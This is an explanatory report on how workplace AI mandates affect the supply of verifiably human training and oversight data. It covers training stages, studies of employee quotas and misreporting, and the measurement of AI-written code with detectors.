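# Workplace AI Mandates and the Supply of Verifiably Human Training Data

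## What human-authored data is and why training relies on it

Human-authored data is text or code that a person wrote, or a judgement that a person made. AI developers have relied on it from the start. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants learn from trillions of words of web pages, books and software, and companies then refine them with examples and ratings from paid workers. For most of that time, developers had little reason to ask whether a person had written the material, because machines could write little of it.

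That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many employers now have an AI mandate, a rule that staff must use AI tools, backed by quotas, usage tracking, performance reviews or promotion criteria. Staff still sign the code, memos, reviews and ratings they hand in, but AI may have written some or all of the content. The worry is that mandates shrink the supply of data that can be shown to be human, harming both the training of AI models and human oversight of them. Whether this worry is justified depends on what counts as human-authored and where in training a human author matters.

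### How a model is built

Training starts with a training corpus, the body of text or code from which a model learns to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, and in English it averages about 0.8 words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, it minimises

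$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

over the whole corpus. Developers call this stage pre-training. Nothing in the procedure checks authorship: if part of the corpus came from an earlier model, the new model fits that model's habits along with everyone else's.

Providers that sell in the European Union publish a summary of each model's training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl (a free archive of scraped web pages), other public and private datasets, and OpenAI's own crawl, which ran until about May 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, has a similar list, including datasets from the code-hosting site GitHub and a crawl that began only in March 2024. Both companies therefore train on web pages from the chatbot era. OpenAI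 lists "human-generated text" separately from synthetic data (training data produced by a model), but describes no test for telling the two apart. The EU form has a question about synthetic data that the provider made or ordered, but none about machine-generated text that a crawler picked up. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's summary, criticizes it for describing the data only at a high level.

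Pre-training yields a model that continues text. To make it answer questions and carry out tasks, developers add a second stage, post-training, much of which begins with worked examples. Each example pairs a request with a good response, which the model learns to imitate token by token. OpenAI and its vendors make such data, and the company reports working with "experienced professionals" to represent real knowledge work. Developers pay for a professional's example on the assumption that it shows how the professional would do the job.

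Then come preference labels. A rater sees a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic describes hiring workers through data platforms for this "preference selection", as well as for safety evaluation. From many such labels developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

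$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Training finds the scores that best fit the labels. The main model then practises on new prompts, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation is a shortcut that trains the main model on the same labels without a separate reward model. Either way, a few people's choices influence everything the model later writes. Both methods assume that human annotators produced the labels and that the labels reflect the preferences of the population those annotators come from. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption formally and remarks that the field has used it widely and "(unconsciously)".

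Another kind of human-authored data is oversight data, which consists of records of people checking, correcting or performing work. Developers use it to train or evaluate the supervision of AI. Examples include code-review comments and a user's rejections of an assistant's proposals during a coding session. Anthropic trains on chats and coding sessions when users permit it. The assistant's side of these sessions is machine-generated, so they are valuable as human data only if a person supplied the user's side.

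### Writing, editing, approving, signing

A person's name can appear on a piece of work because they wrote, edited, approved or signed it. Writing means composing the work by choosing the words, the lines of code or the verdict. Editing means changing part of something that already exists, approving means deciding that it may go ahead, and signing means only attaching a name. An engineer may do all four to one file, or only sign it. Only writing makes an item human-authored. An item is verifiably human if it is human-authored and there is evidence of this that a third party can check. That evidence must concern the item's provenance, which is the history of who or what wrote it, when, and with which tools.

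Researchers who need verifiably human text mostly rely on its age as evidence. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of machine-text detection in Russian, requires human texts to have appeared before 1 January 2022, with two independent methods confirming the date. For *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026), researchers gathered more than 370,000 human texts from eight fields and discarded everything released after ChatGPT. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI prose, uses 50,046 messages from Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, as its reference for human e-mail.

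A text's age is good evidence that no modern chatbot wrote it, but weaker evidence that a person composed every word, since machine translation and fill-in templates are older than ChatGPT. The 803 human documents in the Russian study include 231 listed in the study's registry as template-based or search-engine material.

The definitions are harder to apply when a person and a machine have both worked on the same thing. A programmer might start a function, then press a key to accept the next line an AI tool proposes. The machine composed that line and the person approved it, so the line is not human-authored, though the lines around it may be. Authorship therefore has to be judged by passage rather than by whole file. But Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* that human-written and AI-generated code are often interleaved in real projects, and that AI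 use may leave no reliable trace.

A code change made entirely by an AI agent is machine-written, even if a person carefully reviews and approves it. The same researchers found 302,600 AI-authored commits (saved changes to a code base) in 6,299 GitHub repositories by searching for the account names, e-mail addresses and "co-authored-by" lines that coding tools often leave behind. Such a mark shows that AI was involved, but commits without one may have involved it too. The approval is a separate item of data, and if the reviewer read the change and formed a view, that view is human-authored.

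An AI draft that someone rewrites by hand is the hardest case to classify. Even if the writer replaced every sentence, the choice of points and their order may still be the machine's. The definition depends on who composed each sentence, so the new sentences count as human-authored, and a document that keeps some of the machine's sentences is mixed. Readers can't tell which sentences are which without seeing the drafts. Benchmarks tend to omit these documents, although they are the mixture a mandate is most likely to produce. *ARB* (2026) matches 1,800 human texts with freely written machine texts, machine rewrites of the human texts, and machine rewrites of machine texts, but it has no category for human rewrites of machine texts. The Russian study leaves out human-edited hybrids because they would have required hiring editors.

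A machine translation of a human-written text expresses a person's ideas in machine-generated words. Next-token training teaches a model to predict those words, so the translation is not human-authored data, though the original is.

When a rater copies a rating from a chatbot, the label records the chatbot's choice instead of the rater's judgment. Copying distorts the data differently from carelessness, which Liu, Wang and colleagues model as a coin flip. Suppose people prefer the first answer with probability $p$, the chatbot picks it with probability $q$, and raters copy a share $a$ of their labels. The labels then favour the first answer with probability $(1-a)p + aq$. Coin flips set $q$ at one half, which weakens the majority's preference but never reverses it. A chatbot that usually picks the second answer can reverse it. If $p$ is 60%, $q$ is 10% and raters copy 30% of labels, the labels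 favour the first answer only 45% of the time, and the reward model learns the opposite of the majority's preference.

### Three ways a pool can shrink

People who say the pool of human data is "shrinking" may mean the stock of old text, the yearly flow of new text, or the share of that new text that someone can prove is human-written.

Training does not use up the stock of human-authored text, because a training run only copies it, and a page from 2015 stays human-authored however many models are trained on it. Pages do disappear from the live web, with estimates ranging from 2% to 16% a year, though archives keep copies of many. A developer can still run out of human text it has not yet used.

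In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), revised in 2024 for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated when training would exhaust the stock of human-written text. They started with the size of Google's index, roughly 250 billion pages, and assumed about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After simulating the uncertainties, they arrived at around 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text was good enough to train on, then multiplied the remainder by up to five because a model can benefit from several passes over the same text. Epoch AI's summary of the revision put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Training datasets were growing about 2.4-fold a year, and on that trend a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032,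 most likely around 2028.

The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The researchers pushed the date back after others showed that carefully filtered web text can beat curated collections and that repetition does little harm. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) kept the same range for the stock but drew the milder conclusion that human text might run out before 2030 but data as a whole would not. Images, video and synthetic data could fill the gap, and training in step-by-step reasoning needs little human material. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, tens of millions of human-made tokens led to trillions of generated ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cites the 2026–2032 window.

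These dates are about demand catching up with supply. They would be the same in a world without a single AI mandate.

The yearly flow, by contrast, can fall if people stop writing. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, excluding AI text. Their projection assumes that output per user stays constant and the total grows with the number of users, so it doesn't account for workers who switch from drafting to prompting. Much of that flow is social posts and private messages, while mandates affect work product, most of which employers keep private. *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a rough tally on the personal website Educating Silicon, puts public code at 0.78 trillion tokens and private code at about 20 trillion. Private code reaches a training corpus only if its owner publishes it, lets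 a tool vendor train on it or sells the archive.

Paying people to write replacement text is possible only on a small scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about the same order of magnitude as Common Crawl, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The share of text that is provably human-written can fall even while people write as much as ever, and this is the main concern about mandates. A cut-off date can't be used to certify text written after it. If an employee writes a memo without AI in 2026, nothing in the memo proves it, and a buyer who knows that the employer mandates AI use has reason to doubt every memo from that office. Old text can also be hard to certify because its date may be unknown. Pew Research Center found a publication date in the HTML code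 of only about 10% to 15% of the pages in its crawl samples.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument against mandates runs:

1. Mandates raise the machine-written share of work.
2. That work enters training corpora and label sets without a reliable mark of its origin.
3. The people who use the data treat it as human.
4. The substitution makes the models, or the measurements, worse.
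5. Nobody can cheaply recover the authorship later, record it at the time, or make do with old data instead.

All five premises have to hold for the same kind of data. Internal memos, for example, may satisfy the first premise but never enter a training corpus, while public code may enter one with its AI co-author named in the commit. The first premise is also a causal claim. If staff would have used the tools just as much by choice, the mandate did not cause the rise in the machine-written share.

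The fourth premise is the most open to dispute for pre-training, since developers add synthetic data on purpose. OpenAI used its own earlier models to generate some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. This practice raises fears of model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare patterns and then accuracy. Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, but it found better results in post-training. When developers add synthetic data deliberately, they know where it came from and can choose how much to use, which is an advantage over synthetic data that enters the training set by accident.

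The premise needs a different defence for preference labels and oversight data, because their usefulness depends on whose judgement they record. A chatbot's answer might be more accurate than a human rater's and still be useless for finding out what people prefer, or whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes.

The fifth premise fails if any of its three remedies works well enough for the data at hand. Reusing old data is the cheapest remedy, and it is sufficient for some purposes. The Enron messages, for example, can still serve as a reference for how people write e-mail, but they contain no example of a person reviewing an AI agent's work.

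## How workplace mandates change who writes the work

Most employers require AI use that is easier to log than authorship, such as opening a tool or sending it questions, and few order staff to hand in machine-written work. The first premise, that mandates raise the machine-written share of work, therefore depends partly on how closely logged use tracks authorship. Mandates are common. In a September 2025 survey by the company AI Resume Builder, 58% of 1,295 companies required a certain number of employees to use AI tools, according to IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*. That figure doesn't show how strict the requirements were.

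### What employers measure

The loosest mandates set a general expectation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the e-commerce company Shopify calls effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. It adds that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, so a vague rule can still be strictly enforced. At the consulting firm KPMG, managers assess staff against the firm's AI goals starting with the 2026 review cycle. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that Amazon's home-security business Ring has required every application for promotion since 2025 to explain how the applicant uses AI.

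Meta told employees in 2025 to document their "AI-driven impact", and in 2026 it made this a formal part of reviews that affect promotions and bonuses. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that Google was pushing hard for adoption in February 2026 but had not formally tied it to reviews. A Meta spokesperson told IT Brew that the company judges the impact of the tools, not how much people use them, though it also tracks adoption by team on dashboards. Under any of these rules, an employee could use AI to look things up or test code and still write every word.

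Stricter employers log how often their staff use AI. In February 2026 the consulting company Accenture began monitoring some senior staff's weekly log-ins to its AI tools. It told associate directors and senior managers that they needed "regular adoption" of the tools to be considered for leadership posts. Burleigh notes that the policy exempts staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts. In May 2026 Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week.

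Other employers count how much people use the tools. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), an article on compulsory AI use in Chinese technology companies, describes several cases. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at the phone maker Xiaomi, said team members who have fewer than 100 AI conversations a day can resign. At the games company NetEase, managers call in staff who use very few of their AI points and ask them why. Meta employees built their own leaderboard of the 250 heaviest users, who together consumed more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion. Token counts include the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and an agent left running adds to them even if nobody needs the result.

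Some employers set quotas for how much of the work AI must produce. One internet company in Shenzhen requires each programmer in a department to have AI generate more than 80% of their code. An internal system labels each part of the uploaded code as AI-generated or handwritten and calculates the AI-generated share. The department checks this figure every quarter, and a low one can hurt the programmer's performance rating. A recent graduate there told Huxiu that his share stays around 92%. Another company, which designs cartoon characters, required at least 40% of each month's images to come from AI. One designer there generated 50 or 60 pictures for every one she could publish.

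The most direct mandate bans staff from writing documents themselves. Chen Hang, the founder of the workplace app DingTalk, said in April 2026 that the company has this rule and that he criticises any human-written document he sees. Staff may not take notes in meetings either, because AI produces the minutes and the follow-up.

Only quotas for the share of code written by AI and bans on writing by hand directly address who writes the work. If staff comply and AI-written work is labelled correctly, these mandates raise the machine-written share almost by definition. Mandates based on log-ins, tokens or queries track tool use, and their effect on authorship needs separate evidence.

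### Employers that pulled back

The language-learning company Duolingo announced in April 2025 that it would assess employees on their AI use, but dropped the measure within a year. Some staff had asked whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. Chief executive Luis von Ahn concluded that the company was pushing something that "in some cases did not fit" (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). In April 2026, the marketing-software company Omnisend was offering raises of 2% to 4% to outstanding AI users.

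Besides setting its weekly target, Amazon ranked developers by token consumption on internal leaderboards. According to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), developers ran unnecessary AI tasks to climb the ranking, and Amazon retreated in less than a month, scrapping the initiative before the end of May 2026.

Cost drove many of the later changes. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. Microsoft had introduced token limits by August, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026). On 1 December, *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* (Kervin, 2026) reported caps of between $100 and $1,000, depending on the job. In China, Tencent's leadership has ruled out a token leaderboard, according to Yicai Global's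 *China’s Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens*, although Tencent employees had told Huxiu that the company was starting to publish rankings. A worker at a large Beijing company told Yicai Global that heavy AI use used to count in his favour, but that his supervisor now comes to discuss his output when he has spent half his monthly quota.

A spending cap does little to bring back human-written work, because drafting e-mails and memos uses few tokens compared with running a coding agent. One Accenture consultant's use of Claude Code, a coding tool, cost $500 to $1,000 a month (Waterschoot, *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, 2026). A leaked Accenture memo had put central funding for Claude at $29 per person per month, though the company denies that this is a firm limit. The Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some employers still require workers to use a specific number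 of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, as relayed in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

### The Hong Kong study of a query quota

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how staff respond to a quota. The University of Hong Kong researchers obtained the text and time of every query that employees of a large Chinese medical-device company sent to its internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to all non-production staff on 1 March 2025, but only 14.8% of them had tried it by the end of the month.

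On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered the roughly 5,000 non-production employees to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. Gong, Li and Pu add in a shorter case note that the warning applied to anyone below 180 queries. By the end of April 46% of employees had used the assistant at least once. By the end of June 59.1% had, so about two in five had still never used it despite the fines.

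Employees who took part aimed for the 200-query threshold. In 12% of the monthly records with any use, the employee sent exactly 200 queries, and in 95% the total was 220 or fewer. Economists call this clustering at a threshold "bunching". If people had asked questions only when their work raised them, the totals would have been more spread out. The timing also suggests that they were aiming for the threshold, since each of the last workdays of the month accounted for 7% to 8% of the month's queries, compared with about 3% for a day in the first half.

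The researchers also found that 31% of queries under the 200-query target were repeated, personal or off-task. The true share of filler may be higher, because they counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same person in the same month. They used a language model to judge whether each query concerned work. On a sample of 1,000 queries, the model's labels agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

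Branches complained that the quota took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered it to 100. It announced the change in a memo that some branches took as binding and others as a guideline. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 adopted the lower quota in July, eight adopted it between August and December, and 15 kept the old quota through the end of the year.

This muddle made it possible to estimate the effect of the lower quota. A simple comparison of June with August would mix the new target with holidays, changes in demand and growing familiarity with AI. The researchers instead compared the change in branches that had switched with the change over the same months in branches that had not. Suppose monthly queries per person fall from 100 to 65 in a branch that switches and from 100 to 95 in one that doesn't. The second branch suggests that five queries would have disappeared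 anyway, so the estimated effect is a drop of 30. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and the study's version is

$$Y_{ijt}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta L_{jt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}.$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the number of queries from employee $i$ in branch $j$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ captures the employee's usual level, $\lambda_t$ captures whatever affected everyone that month, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is the remaining variation. The indicator $L_{jt}$ equals 1 once the branch moves to the lower target and 0 before, so $\beta$ is the effect of the move.

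The method assumes that the switching branches would have followed the same trend as the other branches if they had not switched. Several checks support this. The two groups had similar staff and AI use beforehand, their trends did not diverge before a switch, and nothing the researchers measured predicted when a branch would switch. Bunching also stayed near 200 in each branch until that branch adopted the new target.

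Lowering the quota cut monthly use by about 29 queries per employee, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 26 of the 29, and their share of all queries fell from 31% to 18%. Useful queries fell by an estimated 2.7, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with a standard error of 4.6, the loss could be as large as about 12. Among more than 500 sales employees, monthly sales rose by 7%. The researchers can't tell whether sales rose because salespeople gained time, asked better questions or avoided an end-of-month rush.

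This evidence covers employees' queries, not the work they wrote. In the branches that later switched, employees sent an average of 88 queries a month between March and June 2025. About 80 asked for information or advice, and only about six asked the assistant to produce something. Gong and colleagues did not observe whether anyone used the answers, so we can't tell from the logs how much of the text these employees signed came from a machine, or whether that amount rose or fell. After the quota fell, employees sent fewer queries, but a larger share asked for finished output, so the assistant may have written just as much for them.

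### False records in both directions

Filler queries inflate a usage log, but a target for how much of the work AI writes gives employees a reason to want their work recorded as AI-written. In the discussion group for the Shenzhen company's code-labelling system, programmers post screenshots every day and demand to know why the system has counted their AI-written code as handwritten. Some of these complaints are probably justified, since the system is new and has bugs, and it recognises AI code only if programmers follow a set procedure. But programmers gain only when a label is changed to "AI", not when one is corrected to "handwritten".

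Huxiu also describes employees who present plans they wrote themselves as AI-generated so that their superiors will approve them. At a company that demanded daily reports of AI achievements, staff whose work did not suit the tools invented achievements to report. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) likewise reported in November that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them.

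Elsewhere people hide their AI use, with good reason. In experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report after learning whether the employee had used AI for it. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the penalty appears even in workplaces that encourage AI, and describes the head of a recruiting company banning AI-written internal messages. An employee under a mandate may therefore do best to log plenty of AI use but hide it in any particular document.

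Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found people taking steps to hide their use of it. One worker edits AI-written reports to use his own vocabulary and sometimes adds a grammatical error so that colleagues will think a human wrote them. A nursery educator gave a model some of her old observations of children, has it write new ones in her style, and deletes dashes that might reveal that AI wrote them. A technical writer's clients all want her to use AI but insist that detection software must not flag her work. The interviewees came from crowdwork platforms and described their own behaviour to an AI interviewer, so the study is better evidence that these practices exist than of how common they are.

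Many freelancers also don't volunteer to clients that they use AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 16 workers (39%) said they would disclose AI use only if a client asked, and three (7%) said they would not disclose it at all.

Buyers of human data throw away human-written work that is labelled as AI, which makes human data scarcer than it needs to be. They also accept AI work passed off as human, which contaminates their collections. Knowing that a company has a mandate doesn't let buyers correct for either error, because the same mandate encourages some employees to exaggerate their AI use and others to conceal it.

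### Would staff have used AI anyway?

There is good evidence that many workers use AI without being required to. In 2025, 84% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey of more than 49,000 developers used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 90% of respondents to Google's DORA survey used them. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) cites both surveys. The research group METR has found that developers decline to work without AI. But the two surveys include people whose employers require the tools, so they can't show how many would have chosen to use them.

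People who use AI against the rules are clearer evidence of choice. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports on blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that banned AI. Five of the eight admitted to using it secretly. This group is tiny and has an unusually strong motive, since some blind and low-vision professionals find AI especially useful. But *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a broader study, also finds that intrinsic motivation at work strongly predicts adoption, as do education and occupation. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) points out that workers can often get the tools without their employer's help because the tools are cheap and easy to use.

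At the medical-device company, however, 85% of staff ignored the assistant during the month it was available but not required. First use jumped as soon as the company ordered staff to use it. eWeek reported that Meta's internal surveys before its review policy found that large parts of its engineering workforce were not using the available tools consistently. *From Exposure to Adoption* also cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard in which employers' encouragement substantially raised both adoption and intensity of use. Encouragement in that research includes providing the tools, though, which is much milder than threatening a fine.

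The Hong Kong figures don't show how much the order itself achieved. A month is a short time to adopt a new tool, and some of the 31% of employees who first used it in April might have started using it by autumn anyway. The logs also don't show who was already using a public chatbot. Gong and colleagues say they cannot identify the effect of introducing the mandate, because it reached every branch at once. Their causal estimates concern only the later reduction.

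He and colleagues faced the same obstacle at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. Some developers had started using the coding tool Cursor well before the announcement. Most began using Claude Code after it, but the company introduced that tool at around the same time, so the effect of the mandate is hard to separate from the effect of access. Of 564 developers in the main sample, 113 never adopted AI. The share of code changes that the company labelled as AI-authored rose most steeply after the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, five months after the mandate. The stronger model is at least as plausible a cause of that rise as the mandate.

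Mandates probably sped up a change that was coming anyway for software developers. The case for a lasting effect is stronger for office staff who showed little interest in AI, but the best study of them measured questions and not documents. Quotas for AI-written code and bans on writing code by hand should have the largest effect per employee, but nobody has yet compared the work of people under such rules with that of similar people outside them.

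### What would separate the two

Measuring the effect of a mandate requires comparing offices that have the same AI tools, where only some make their use compulsory. The effect at any date is the machine-written share of work in offices with a mandate minus the share in offices where AI is optional. Comparing the same office before and after a mandate overstates the effect if voluntary use is also rising. For example, if the share rises from 10% to 60% in a year under a mandate, and reaches 45% over that year where AI is optional, the mandate accounts for only 15 points of the 50-point rise.

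An employer could produce this evidence by introducing a mandate in randomly chosen branches first, as the medical-device company accidentally did when it relaxed its quota. Researchers would have to record which passages of the finished work a person typed and which came from a tool, including tools the employer didn't supply. Asking staff would not be enough. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people's reports of their own AI use ran up to 40% below their reports of other people's. A quota, however, gives staff a reason to overstate their use. The employer should also have no access to individual results, or staff would treat the measurement as another target.

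Researchers can also measure a mandate's effect when a company drops it, but the result is harder to interpret. If staff keep producing as much machine-written work afterwards, they may have wanted to use AI all along, or the mandate may have made it a habit. Only a comparison with offices that never had the mandate can distinguish between these explanations.

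## How much new code and text is machine-written

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30% of the Python functions that US developers published on GitHub. By July 2026, roughly a third of the dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Figures for other kinds of work range from under 1% to as much as 90%, and much of that spread comes from how people measure AI use. Some researchers count only work whose makers say they used AI. Others run a classifier on individual items, or estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection from how often certain words occur.

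### Counting declared use

Many coding tools leave their name in the record of a commit, so counting these marks gives a minimum for AI use. According to *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk found that fewer than 1% of commits to fifteen large open-source projects in the first half of 2026 named an AI agent as the author or an AI tool on a co-author line. *A year of AI disclosure* also counted two other kinds of mark, and found marks on 4.13% of commits over the same six months in 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the software packages that other software depends on most.

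Most of the difference comes from the choice of projects. Counting more kinds of mark added about half a percentage point, while the wider sample added three. RedMonk gave priority to projects written in C, an older programming language, whereas the larger set has many smaller, newer repositories that companies run. Even in the larger set, ten repositories account for 41% of the marked commits, and most active repositories have none.

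The monthly rate in the larger set rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Most of the rise came in February and March, from one tool. Claude Code's co-author line appeared on 97 commits in December and 2,037 in March, while GitHub Copilot's went from one commit to two. Anthropic released two new models in February, so developers may well have started using Claude Code more. But the count depends heavily on which tools add a co-author line, because it misses all code from tools that don't.

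By July 2026, 353 of the same repositories had files telling coding agents how to work on the project. In 125 of those, no commit all year declared any AI involvement. Some of these 125 projects probably used agents without declaring it, though an instruction file doesn't prove that anyone ran one.

*Agentic Much* (2026) counted projects instead of commits. In a sample of 128,018 projects, 12.08% had files left by coding agents as of February 2026, and another 11.51% had traces only in their commits. Together these groups make up nearly a quarter of the sample, although a single trace is enough for a project to qualify. Older assistants that complete a line inside the programmer's editor leave no explicit trace, so neither count includes them.

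Some counts of AI-written code can't be converted into a share of all code. Liu and colleagues collected 302,600 AI-authored commits from a sample that included only repositories with at least one such commit. Dividing that count by all the commits in those repositories would overstate AI use on GitHub as a whole.

The lower bound is also more reliable for AI involvement than for AI authorship, because a co-author line doesn't record whether the tool wrote the whole change or only fixed a typo.

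### Classifying Python functions

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much AI-written code developers publish, whether or not they declare it. They trained a detector, a program that examines finished code and estimates whether a machine wrote it.

The researchers began with about 4,000 Python functions that they could treat as human-written. Some came from code that developers put on GitHub in 2018, before capable code generators existed. Others came from HumanEval and HumanEval-X, two collections of programming problems with solutions. They added these so that their human examples wouldn't all date from one year, since programming style changes over time.

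They then made a machine-written version of each human function. One language model read the function and described in English what it did and its inputs and outputs. A second model wrote a new function from that description alone. Since both versions do the same job, a classifier can't tell them apart by subject and has to rely on how the code is written. Earlier work had used a single model for both steps, which kept the machine-written versions too close to the originals.

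The classifier is built on GraphCodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code, with an extra layer that labels code "human" or "AI". Daniotti and colleagues trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. When given a random pair of functions from the test set, one machine-written and one human-written, it rates the machine-written one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time.

Finally, they ran it on 31 million functions from commits made between 2019 and 2024. The commits came from all the developers they could locate in the United States and from samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of five other countries. They counted a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines, so the estimate covers new and heavily rewritten functions but not small edits to existing ones, where human and AI-written lines are most likely to mix.

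### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The share of functions that a detector flags is not the share that machines wrote, because the detector misses some machine-written functions and wrongly flags some human ones. Let $y$ be the true machine-written share, $s$ the detection rate (the share of machine-written items the detector flags) and $f$ the false positive rate. The flagged share $d$ is then

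$$d = s\,y + f\,(1-y),$$

and solving for $y$ gives

$$y=\frac{d-f}{s-f}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 30% of functions. If it catches 85% of machine-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, the true machine-written share is (30 − 5) / (85 − 5), or about 31%. This is close to the flagged share because the misses and false alarms almost cancel out. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of human-written functions instead, the true share is (30 − 10) / (85 − 10), or about 27%.

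The detection rate can matter even more. If developers switch to a newer model whose code the detector was not trained on, the detector may catch only 60% of machine-written functions. With the false positive rate back at 5%, the same 30% flagged share would then imply a true share of 45%.

When machine-written work is rare, false positives can make up most of what a detector flags. If a detector flags 6% of items and has a 5% false positive rate, the true share of machine-written items is only about 1%. A 10% false positive rate would give a negative share, which is impossible, so that rate doesn't fit the material. Researchers measure the detector's error rates on test sets and have to assume they hold for the code or text being studied.

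With this correction, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of US Python functions in December 2024. The share was about 24% in Germany, about 23% in France, 22% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The later version, published in *Science* as *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the US share at 29%. In the first version, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

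The corrected US share was zero in 2020, so two years of changing style had not led the classifier to mistake human code for machine-written code. Nobody can repeat that check for 2024, since no large body of code from that year is certain to be human. The machine-written examples also came from only three OpenAI models working from tidy descriptions, while developers in 2024 used many tools, often inside half-finished files. If the classifier catches less of that code than it caught in testing, the 30% estimate is too low.

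### Old code as a control, and where AI code turns up

Code from before the AI era is useful for testing detectors because anything they flag as machine-written is a false positive. Researchers can be surer that a person wrote older code, but it is less like what people write now.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares about 40,000 files from 2008–2010, taken from 172 open-source repositories, with an equal number that 11 language models wrote for 165 programming tasks. People almost certainly wrote the older files. But code from 2010 uses different libraries and conventions from code written today, and the two sets cover different subjects, with web and application code making up 56% of the machine-written files and only 26% of the human ones. A detector could score well on this material partly by recognising old code, and it would then flag too much modern human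 code as AI.

Wang and colleagues applied their detector to commits from 2022 to 2025 in the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. They found AI code concentrated in tests, documentation, glue code (which connects existing components) and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). People still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration. If this is right, the overall percentage of AI code is a poor guide to the supply of any particular kind of human code. A developer looking for human-written tests to train a model on would face a much worse shortage than one looking for human-written algorithms.

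Part of the pattern may come from the detector, however. Tests and boilerplate are predictable whoever writes them, and many detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine writing.

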